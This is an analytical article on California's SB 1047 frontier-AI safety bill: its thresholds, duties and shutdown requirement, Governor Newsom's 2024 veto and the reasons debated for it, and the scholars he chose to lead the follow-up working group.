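# Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 and the frontier AI working group that followed

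## The bill on the governor's desk in September 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The same day, he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state develop an alternative. They went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in 2025. On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a different law on frontier models.

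State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. There was no federal law on the subject, and Wiener said the bill drew heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI from the year before. The bill would have applied to any AI company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices, which is why Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called it a de facto national standard. But it covered a narrow set of dangers, which the Office of Senator Scott Wiener listed in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and automated crime. Other bills that year addressed deepfakes and online privacy.

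### Which models the bill covered

Almost every duty in the bill fell on the developer of a "covered model", so the bill's reach depended mainly on how it defined that term. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a newly trained model was covered only if its training met two tests. It had to use more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and that computing had to cost more than $100 million, as reasonably estimated by the developer from average market prices for cloud computing when training began. A model that passed the compute threshold with only $90 million of computing was not covered.

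The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data to change its internal parameters, or "weights". A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it.

| | Compute test before 2027 | Compute test from 2027 | Cost test |
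|---|---|---|---|
| Newly trained model | More than 10^26 operations | The Government Operations Agency's figure | More than $100 million |
| Fine-tuned covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The Government Operations Agency's figure | More than $10 million |

The bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating both compute figures by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much computing had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds in federal rules, and advice from academics, industry and the open-source community. If it missed the deadline, the original figures would stay in force until it acted.

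The agency could not have changed the dollar figures, which moved only with consumer prices. Even if it had used its power to lower the compute threshold a long way, the bill would not have covered a model that cost $20 million to train from scratch. Covering that model would have taken a new statute.

A developer also had some duties for copies of its model that other people used or modified. The bill defined "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. This part worried open-source developers, who publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and alter them. The definition was oddly drafted. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so a less expensive fine-tune was neither a covered model nor a derivative.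 But the original developer's testing still had to address what others might do to the model afterwards, whether by fine-tuning it or by removing its safeguards, so the gap probably mattered less in practice than the wording suggests.

### What developers had to do

The duties all aimed at preventing "critical harm", which had four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
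- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The bill required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The developer then had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. It could largely choose its own tests and safeguards, and no state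 body had to approve a model before training or release.

The bill required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, the developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior executive would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

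The bill's most famous provision required a "full shutdown" capability, which the press called a kill switch. A developer had to be able to stop training a model and to stop every copy under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines, so a company could still publish a model's weights.

The bill would have protected employees who reported to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that their company was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even to models below the bill's thresholds, and no one had to have broken a law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers would have had the same protection. Companies would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone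 who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages and injunctions. The attorney general could also seek a civil penalty if a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A developer that neglected its protocol without causing or threatening any such harm risked an injunction but not this penalty.

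Finally, the bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The board's main power would have been to veto the Government Operations Agency's regulations, including any new compute thresholds. The governor would thus have had a good deal of influence over the thresholds through these appointments.

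### The votes and the two camps

The Senate first passed the bill on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1. Wiener amended it heavily on August 15 after advice from industry, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, also names 48 Assembly members who voted yes. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, so the Senate's 30 votes would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short.

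Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, along with Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. They argued mainly that a catastrophe from an advanced model was plausible enough to justify precautions, and that companies would not take enough of them voluntarily. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reports that the AI company Anthropic thought the bill good on balance but did not fully endorse it. Opponents included Meta, OpenAI, venture capitalists, Representative Nancy Pelosi and several prominent researchers, including Fei-Fei Li. They argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive it out of California, and would put legal risk on developers for what other people did with their models. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), in its September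 6 letter asking for a veto, complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability".

The Chamber's wording fits the final text badly. An earlier draft would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, but the Legislature passed a standard of "reasonable care", which already applies to most risky activities. A court would have considered the quality of the company's protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. A stronger version of the complaint is that nobody yet knew what reasonable care in training a frontier model consisted of, so a company could try in good faith to comply and learn years later that a court thought it had failed. Supporters replied that AI developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under existing law. If that is right, the bill would have added less liability than the Chamber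 feared.

Both camps put pressure on the governor. More than 4,000 supporters phoned his office in September, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, and over 7,000 people signed a petition. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), though that sum also covered dozens of other policies. The same article cites a 2023 Pew Research Center finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in their daily lives, but this general mood is a poor guide to what Californians thought of compute thresholds and audits.

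### What Newsom let slip

In September 2023, before SB 1047 existed, Newsom issued an executive order on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The order told state agencies to analyze the threats that AI posed to California's critical infrastructure, according to his later veto message. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints that message. It also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who objected that, because of the order, would-be state contractors had to document all their uses of generative AI.

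Newsom extended this approach by signing SB 896, which wrote parts of the order into statute. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2024), the state's emergency services office was already working with frontier model companies on risks to the energy system, with water and communications to follow. These measures focused on the places where AI might do damage, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated the models themselves, starting before anyone had put them to use.

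The clearest public hints of a veto came on Tuesday, September 17, at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. In *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024), the Office of the Governor of California had announced an afternoon conversation on AI, climate change and the state's business climate. The setting was friendly, since Benioff is the godfather of Newsom's oldest child.

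Newsom said he wanted rules that supported risk-taking but not recklessness. He said SB 1047 made this hard because of its "outsized impact" and the "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and added, "I can't solve for everything." He also worried about the state's lead in the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), and he called some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical".

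Newsom signed several bills against election deepfakes during the same conversation, a gesture he admitted was a bit of a "stunt", according to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*. Deepfakes were already circulating, and Newsom had been angry about a doctored recording of Vice President Kamala Harris that Musk had shared. But no AI model had yet caused harm on the scale SB 1047 addressed, so a bill written to prevent a first catastrophe could hardly meet his demand for demonstrable risks.

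The chilling effect on open source is harder to judge. Hobbyists and small companies spent far less than the bill's thresholds of $100 million for training a model and $10 million for fine-tuning one, so it put no developer's duties on them. It could still have hurt them indirectly if a large company such as Meta, whose free models many of them build on, had stopped publishing weights because of the legal risk. Nobody could say in September 2024 how likely that was.

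Newsom openly said he felt pulled both ways. He told the Dreamforce audience that he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he thought even its strongest promoters shared. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had watched two leaders in the field argue over the bill backstage, one telling him "absolutely" to sign it and the other "absolutely not". The newspaper also reported him saying, days before the veto, that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that the outcome of a bill like this depends on how persuasive the last caller was.

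Forecasters disagreed about what Newsom would do. A participant in one online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, took 15% as the base rate for vetoes and asked why the estimate for this bill was so much higher. Replies cited Newsom's presidential ambitions and his exposure to pressure from national Democrats, since he alone would take the blame. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, thought a veto was even more likely. One snapshot of Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* from before the decision put a veto at 77%, a signature at 17%, and no action at 6%. If Newsom had taken no action, the bill would have become law without his signature after September 30. He vetoed it and returned it to the Senate one day before that deadline.

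## What the veto message argued, and whether it holds

Newsom explained the veto in a short letter to the State Senate. In it, Newsom (2024) made four complaints about SB 1047:

- The money and computing power that go into a model are a poor guide to its danger, and small specialized models may turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, or more so.
- A law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security".
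- The bill took no account of whether people use a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- Rules for such a young technology have to adapt, and they should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and bad actors should face severe consequences. He thought a California-only law might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. On paper, he shared Wiener's view that the state should have a safety law but disagreed about how to design it.

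### Size as a stand-in for danger

Newsom described a choice between regulating models by their cost and computation and evaluating their "actual risks" whatever their size. SB 1047 did some of both. Its cost and computation thresholds determined which developers it covered, and those developers had to test their models for actual risks. Some filter of this kind is hard to avoid, because somebody has to decide which models need expensive tests before anyone has tested them.

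It is fair to question whether compute was a good filter, and some of the best evidence for Newsom's side had appeared only that month. In mid-September, OpenAI released its o1 models, which write out long hidden reasoning before they answer. Dean Ball explained in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a Lawfare podcast with the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, that o1 gains ability from computing done during use as well as in training. Although o1 led the benchmarks at the time, Ball thought it probably fell below the bill's thresholds, and that the smaller o1-mini fell far below them. Frazier added the example of OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained on a smaller but better set of data.

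So the thresholds would probably have missed some very capable models, but that is a weaker conclusion than Newsom's. Neither o1 nor OLMo was a small specialized model with unusual power to do harm, and he gave no example of one. If a threshold misses dangerous models, the obvious remedy is to lower it or add a second test. His complaint is therefore a stronger objection to the bill's fixed dollar figures than to its adjustable compute figures.

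Newsom warned of a "false sense of security," but a partial law leaves people less safe than no law only if they relax because of it, and he offered no evidence that they would. He had also just signed partial laws himself. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists AB 2655, which requires online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content but covers only those with at least a million users in California, even though a deepfake can also do damage on a smaller platform.

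According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Wiener complained that, by Newsom's account, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom found the bill too broad, and JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gave the same reason in its headline, although his plainest objection was that the bill covered too few models. Both criticisms can be true, because a poorly designed rule can cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. But covering small models could mean regulating the startups and universities that SB 1047 left alone.

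### Rules for models and rules for uses

Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. This was misleading, because the bill would have placed the duties on the model's developer, and they would have been the same however the model was used. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

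The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a better case for the same position in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He asked readers to imagine a 1984 law requiring chip makers to show they had taken reasonable care to keep their chips from causing disasters. He argued that this law would make little sense because the same image sensor can go into a phone or a hidden camera, and the danger depends on the finished device. Lee applied the same reasoning to AI models, which companies build into products. A regulator needs to know whether the product can act in the physical world, who buys it and whether a human oversees its decisions. Lee admitted that rules for finished systems could easily be stricter than SB 1047.

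To see how the approaches differ, suppose one company trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million. A startup trains a specialized biology model from scratch for $5 million. A third company then spends $12 million fine-tuning the general model.

SB 1047 would have covered the general model, which passes both the compute and cost tests, but not the biology model, which costs a twentieth of the required amount. The general model's computing costs $0.75 per 10^18 operations. At that price, the $5 million spent on the biology model would buy about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the compute threshold.

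The $12 million fine-tune meets the $10 million cost test, but at the same computing price that money buys only 1.6 × 10^25 operations, about half of the 3 × 10^25 the bill required. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), that makes it a "covered model derivative". The company that did the fine-tuning has no developer's duties, and the general model's developer must take reasonable care that the new version does not pose an unreasonable risk. But if the price of computing had dropped to $0.40 per 10^18 operations before the fine-tuning began, the same $12 million would have bought 3 × 10^25 operations, and the fine-tuning company would have become a developer with its own duties. Responsibility therefore depends on the price of cloud computing rather than on what the model can do, which is a point in Newsom's favor.

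Lawmakers have drafted use-based rules, though Newsom did not. Colorado had already passed a law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to Legal Dive's report on the veto. A later California bill, AB 1018, had similar aims for decisions about jobs, finance and housing, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). The table applies a rule based on the three tests in Newsom's letter: high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data.

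| | SB 1047 | Use-based rule | What SB 1047 misses | What the use-based rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, $150 million | Developer must test it and follow a protocol | Duties if an employer screens applicants with it, none if a shop drafts emails with it | Biased hiring and other everyday harms | Dangerous abilities before anyone deploys it, and users who ignore the law |
| Biology model, $5 million | No duties | Duties if a hospital runs it on patient records | Any danger it poses, however great | Weapons work, unless the rule names biological design as a high-risk use |
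| Fine-tune, $12 million | The general model's developer answers for it | Same as for the general model | Carelessness by the company that did the fine-tuning | Same as for the general model |

A use-based rule works on people who have something to lose by breaking it, such as an employer who screens applicants with AI. The employer can be found, has a reputation to protect, and knows far more about the hiring decision than the model's developer does. Such a rule is unlikely to deter a terrorist. Scott Alexander, who gave the supporters' account on his blog Astral Codex Ten, imagined al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models and asked whether the group would comply with California regulations. Mowshowitz similarly argued that people can quickly adapt a general model to any purpose, and that a company has no control over what they do with it once it has published the weights.

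The better approach therefore depends on the harm. SB 1047 covered only mass casualties and damage on a similar scale, and for those harms the developer may be the last law-abiding party with any control. Newsom's complaint is a good reason to have other laws for hiring and medicine, but a weak reason to reject this one. The strongest argument against regulating models is still the risk that Meta would stop publishing its weights, which Lee found easy to imagine.

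Use-based rules also have drawbacks. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball warned that "high stakes" tends to expand until it covers nearly everything valuable, noting that American policymakers already count casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure. He preferred to start from existing law and add to it only where experience showed a gap, as with malicious deepfakes. Rozenshtein was less worried. He said on the podcast that going sector by sector was the only plausible future, and gave the example of lawyers, who already have a duty to check that the cases in an AI-written brief exist.

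### What counts as empirical

Newsom did not define "empirical trajectory analysis". In a press release the same day, his office used a similar phrase to describe the work it was giving Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, a "science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". The term seems to mean a study of how fast AI's abilities and dangers are growing, which lawmakers could use to decide what to regulate and when.

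SB 1047 was fairly adaptable. It provided for yearly updates to the compute thresholds and required each company to review its safety protocol every year in light of industry practice. Newsom praised the federal U.S. AI Safety Institute for its evidence-based guidance. The bill required developers to consider that guidance and required the state's auditing rules to be consistent with it. Its dollar thresholds and definition of critical harm were more rigid.

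Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped craft it. This is not a very good reply, since other leading researchers opposed the bill. He made a better argument to KQED, saying that people already try to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, so the question is whether AI will make this easier.

In September 2024 there was no agreed answer to that question. Ball said that much of the fight over SB 1047 was a disagreement about where AI capabilities were heading, and that people inside the companies knew far more about this than people outside. This is also an argument against the veto, because an empirical study of AI's trajectory would need the kind of information that the bill's test records, audits and yearly statements would have produced. Ball wanted to start with transparency, and thought that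 audits of companies' safety plans and protections for whistleblowers might do well as separate bills.

Newsom's demand for evidence also conflicts with his concession that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, unless results from testing count as evidence. His references to "demonstrable risks" and "actual threats" leave it unclear whether he would accept test results or only past harm.

### How the two camps responded

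Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations", and said it left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. But he was glad that Newsom agreed the risks were real. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, called the decision disappointing and accused many of the bill's opponents of spreading misinformation. He thought the fight over the bill had still done some good by making developers more aware that they already had to exercise reasonable care.

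Teri Olle directs Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's co-sponsors. She blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" and said that the vast majority of Californians wanted their leaders to put AI safety first. Polling partly supports her. The AI Policy Institute, which had earlier found strong support for the bill, ran a new poll with wording that Ball, a critic of the bill, had helped make neutral. It found 62% in favor of SB 1047 and 25% against, according to Mowshowitz, who conceded that most voters had not thought much about the issue.

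Jack Clark of Anthropic was more diplomatic. He called the bill imperfect but a "promising first step". He said its core idea, that developers should have meaningful safety policies and that someone should be able to check that they follow them, was a prerequisite for a large and thriving AI industry. He then welcomed the news that Newsom shared this view. Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom was acting on principle, but thought Clark was right to treat him as if he were.

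Opponents of the bill welcomed the veto. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that AI rules should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should make them. Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, Politico, 2024) reports that the investors Reid Hoffman, Ron Conway and Garry Tan also praised or thanked the governor. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute was more measured. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (2024), he thought the veto could lead to more pragmatic rules.

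Nancy Pelosi posted her thanks within an hour, crediting Newsom with helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". Neither she, Lofgren nor Barrera took up his complaint that the bill left out small models.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, immediately noticed that Pelosi's praise for the veto conflicted with Newsom's reasoning. The bill exempted small models to spare small companies, he wrote, and Newsom treated the exemption as a fault in his letter. Pelosi was thanking Newsom for protecting people whose models he had just suggested were too lightly regulated.

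The journalist Kelsey Piper went further, asking whether a single person in California believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. She said he would have vetoed a more comprehensive one too. Mowshowitz agreed, and attributed the veto to some mixture of worry about the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. Alexander wrote that there was "zero" constituency for rejecting SB 1047 because it went too easy on small models.

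But Newsom asked for rules that follow risk, not for SB 1047's duties to extend to every small model, and a small model can come from a large company. A law could cover biology models that meet some threshold of danger without affecting most startups. The blog Strange Loop Canon interpreted him in roughly this way, as a governor worried about regulating general capabilities instead of uses.

Ball, too, believed at least part of the letter. He pointed to the 17 AI bills that Newsom had signed that session and to the letter's passages on guardrails and a California-only law, and concluded that the governor intended to regulate AI further. That leaves open whether concern about small models led Newsom to veto the bill. On the podcast Ball called the letter "very confusing", though he thought Newsom had a point about thresholds. Rozenshtein doubted that any amount of rereading would explain the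 decision.

Two facts favor the critics. At Dreamforce, twelve days before the veto, Newsom had said he worried about a chilling effect on open source, but he did not mention open source in his letter. And Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. That same weekend, when Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill on driverless trucks, he said he had offered several amendments that its backers did not accept, according to the Los Angeles Times. If small models had been his main concern about SB 1047, he could have proposed an amendment there too. This is only suggestive, since governors do not always negotiate. The critics are probably right that small models were not the deciding reason for the veto, and Ball is probably right that Newsom meant what he wrote about regulating AI in future.

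The deciding factor in the veto is harder to establish. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. White and Korte found that the bill's opponents had hired prominent lobbying firms, some with principals who had ties to Newsom. But Newsom had also signed a law against addictive social media feeds that year despite opposition from technology groups. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing" of Newsom's relations with the industry.

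The other explanations for the veto are conjecture. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, suggested that anyone considering a run for president would be afraid to anger technology donors. Alexander, relying partly on anonymous supporters of the bill, guessed that Newsom owed Conway favors. Ball thought Newsom had probably timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers game, when few people would notice. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign. The industry certainly did campaign against the bill, but donations and lobbying show only that opponents had access to the governor, not that they changed his mind. Newsom's own explanation, given at Dreamforce, needs the least guesswork. He said he feared the bill would hurt an industry California dominates.

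### The stock-market test

Mowshowitz tried to check whether that fear was reasonable. If SB 1047 had seriously threatened AI companies, he argued, the shares of firms such as Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft should have risen when its chances fell. On September 17, the day of the Dreamforce remarks, traders on the betting site Polymarket cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 46% to 20%, but he saw no substantial movement in share prices. Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, and he again saw no major movement when markets reopened on Monday, September 30. Mowshowitz gave the most weight to Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry and would suffer from any large slowdown.

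He raised two difficulties himself. Investors might have already expected the veto, though the Polymarket odds suggest they were not certain of it. News of possible damage at Spruce Pine, a source of quartz for the chip industry, could also have pushed prices down on the Monday and hidden a rise.

A bigger problem is that the test cannot detect moderate harm. Suppose the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 5%. The share price should then have risen by about 1.3% when the bill's chances of becoming law fell by 26 percentage points, and by about 1% when the veto removed the last 20 points. Nvidia's shares often move more than that on an ordinary day. If the bill would have cut the company's value by 30%, the two rises would have been roughly 8% and 6%, large enough to notice. So the flat prices are decent evidence that investors did not expect SB 1047 to wreck the industry, but they do not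 rule out a smaller expected loss. They are also weak evidence about the effect on open-source developers and startups, the groups many opponents worried about most, because few of them have publicly traded shares.

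## The choice of Li, Cuéllar and Chayes

On the day of the veto, Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to produce the kind of evidence that he said SB 1047 lacked. His office announced in a press release that the three would help the state develop "workable guardrails" for deploying generative AI, concentrating on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. Newsom also promised to keep working with the Legislature in its next session.

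In the release, Newsom's office set no deadline and did not mention a report or use the name "working group". The name and a plan came ten weeks later, on December 11, in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024). The co-leads planned to review recent research on what frontier models can do and how they might cause harm, and to share a draft in the first quarter of 2025. They would then collect comments, perhaps through workshops and written submissions, and publish a final report by summer for the governor and Legislature to consider. They kept to this timetable. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced the draft on March 18, 2025, and the final report on June 17.

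Newsom's office had asked for guardrails for *deploying* generative AI, which matched his preference for regulating uses. In their December update, the co-leads wrote instead about guardrails for its *development*, which SB 1047 would have regulated. The update is too brief to show whether they meant anything by the change.

The co-leads also said that the work was their own scholarship and did not represent their institutions' positions. This disclaimer is common, but it is slightly at odds with the September release, in which Chayes offered her whole college's help with "policy recommendations". The co-leads also expected scholars at their institutions to contribute to the draft.

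The group could only advise, unlike the Board of Frontier Models proposed in SB 1047. But Newsom could pick its leaders from any field and without the Senate's approval.

### An existing partnership

Continuity was the only reason Newsom's office gave for choosing these three. In his 2023 executive order, Newsom had told state agencies to pursue a partnership on generative AI with UC Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society, where Chayes was dean, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which Li co-directed. Both women mentioned the partnership in their statements for the release.

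Continuity is a weaker explanation for the choice of Cuéllar. He had taught at Stanford for two decades, but by 2024 he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank that was not one of the partners.

The partnership had already held a summit on May 29, 2024, at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. Two state agencies and the two university bodies organized it, and more than 100 people attended, according to Stanford HAI's *Governor Newsom Convenes GenAI Leaders for Landmark Summit* (2024). Newsom interviewed Li and Chayes on stage, so he had heard some of their views four months before he chose them.

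Li worried that a bill to regulate AI models by size, as measured by computing power, might hurt smaller developers while protecting big technology companies, according to Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI*. The outlet did not name the bill, but Li almost certainly meant SB 1047, which the Senate had passed eight days earlier. She also called a crisis on the scale of human extinction more science fiction than reality, and described disinformation, bias and privacy as "much more real problems".

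Newsom asked whether 2024 might bring the last free and fair election. Chayes thought it was possible, and Li agreed that the threat to democracy was real. Newsom also said he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries", and he made a similar point at Dreamforce in September.

Parts of this conversation resemble the veto message. Li and Newsom both disliked size thresholds, and both wanted lawmakers to focus on dangers they considered real. But Li feared that a size rule would burden small developers, whereas Newsom objected that it would leave out small models. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. That does not contradict Li's remark about extinction, an outcome far beyond SB 1047's minimum for a critical harm, but the emphasis is very different. Many other people were arguing against size thresholds that summer, so the resemblance is not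 evidence that Newsom got the idea from her.

### Li's article against the bill

Li, whom journalists often call the "godmother of AI", is the best known of the three. She created ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures that helped start the modern AI boom, and was chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. Members of Congress and the Biden administration had sought her views, according to CalMatters (2025).

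Li was also a prominent opponent of SB 1047. On August 6, 2024, three weeks before the Assembly voted, she published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* in Fortune (Li, 2024). She called the bill well-meaning but argued that it would do the most damage to universities, the public sector and small technology companies.

Li first argued that when someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer responsible as well as the misuser, although no developer can predict every use. This overstates what the final text would have done. To win a penalty over someone else's misuse, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken the bill's rules, for instance by failing to take reasonable care. Li was right that developers would have had to think about what other people might do with their models.

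Li also argued that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community" because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete. Jacobin called the claim false. That is correct for the bill's final text, because the shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

Li's argument about universities was partly better. Students and academics study models whose weights companies publish, and they would lose out if the legal risk led those companies to stop publishing them. But Li also warned that the bill might one day regulate academic models directly. She admitted that these models fell below the threshold at the time, and with the cost test set at $100 million, they were unlikely to reach it soon.

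Finally, she complained that the bill used an "arbitrary threshold" and ignored bias and deepfakes. This complaint is the part of the article closest to Newsom's veto message. It is a weak criticism of SB 1047 because other bills dealt with deepfakes.

Li opposed SB 1047 but called legislation "critical to the safe and effective advancement of AI". She had offered to work with Wiener on a different bill before Newsom picked her.

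Other opponents of the bill used the article. The California Chamber of Commerce publicized it the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Pelosi cited it in her statement against the bill, as did members of Congress in a letter, according to Jacobin. Pelosi said Li was "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher".

None of them mentioned that Li had founded World Labs, an AI startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The author's note with her article described her only as a computer scientist. Fortune did mention the company in its report on the veto, by which time it had raised $230 million. The organizers of the May summit had listed Li as on leave from her Stanford professorship, according to Stanford HAI's *Joint California Summit on Generative AI*.

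World Labs may have had little to fear from SB 1047. To train a covered model, it would have had to pass the compute threshold and spend more than two-fifths of all the money it had raised on computing for that one model. But a startup can raise more money, and its investors had interests in many other AI companies. Fortune's readers should have been told about the company. Still, the article's arguments have to be judged on their merits, and the one about the kill switch is wrong.

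### Cuéllar and Chayes

Neither Cuéllar nor Chayes appears to have taken a public position on SB 1047.

Cuéllar, a lawyer, served on the California Supreme Court from early 2015 until late 2021, when he left to lead Carnegie. Newsom's office did not mention his time on the court, as At the Lectern's *Governor enlists former Justice Cuéllar to help develop AI “guardrails”* (2024) pointed out. The omission was strange because much of the fight over SB 1047 concerned how a court would interpret "reasonable care", and he was the only one of the three who had been a judge.

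Before joining the court, Cuéllar co-directed Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar*. He had also worked in the White House and federal agencies under two presidents. His background gave the group some experience of security threats, though AI safety was not the main field of any of its leaders.

In September 2024, while Cuéllar was its president, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published an explainer on SB 1047. Carnegie set out the objections of Li and other critics along with Wiener's replies, so the explainer does not show what Cuéllar himself thought. In his statement for Newsom's release, Cuéllar said that frontier AI brought potentially enormous benefits and "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment", a view that people on either side of the debate could have held.

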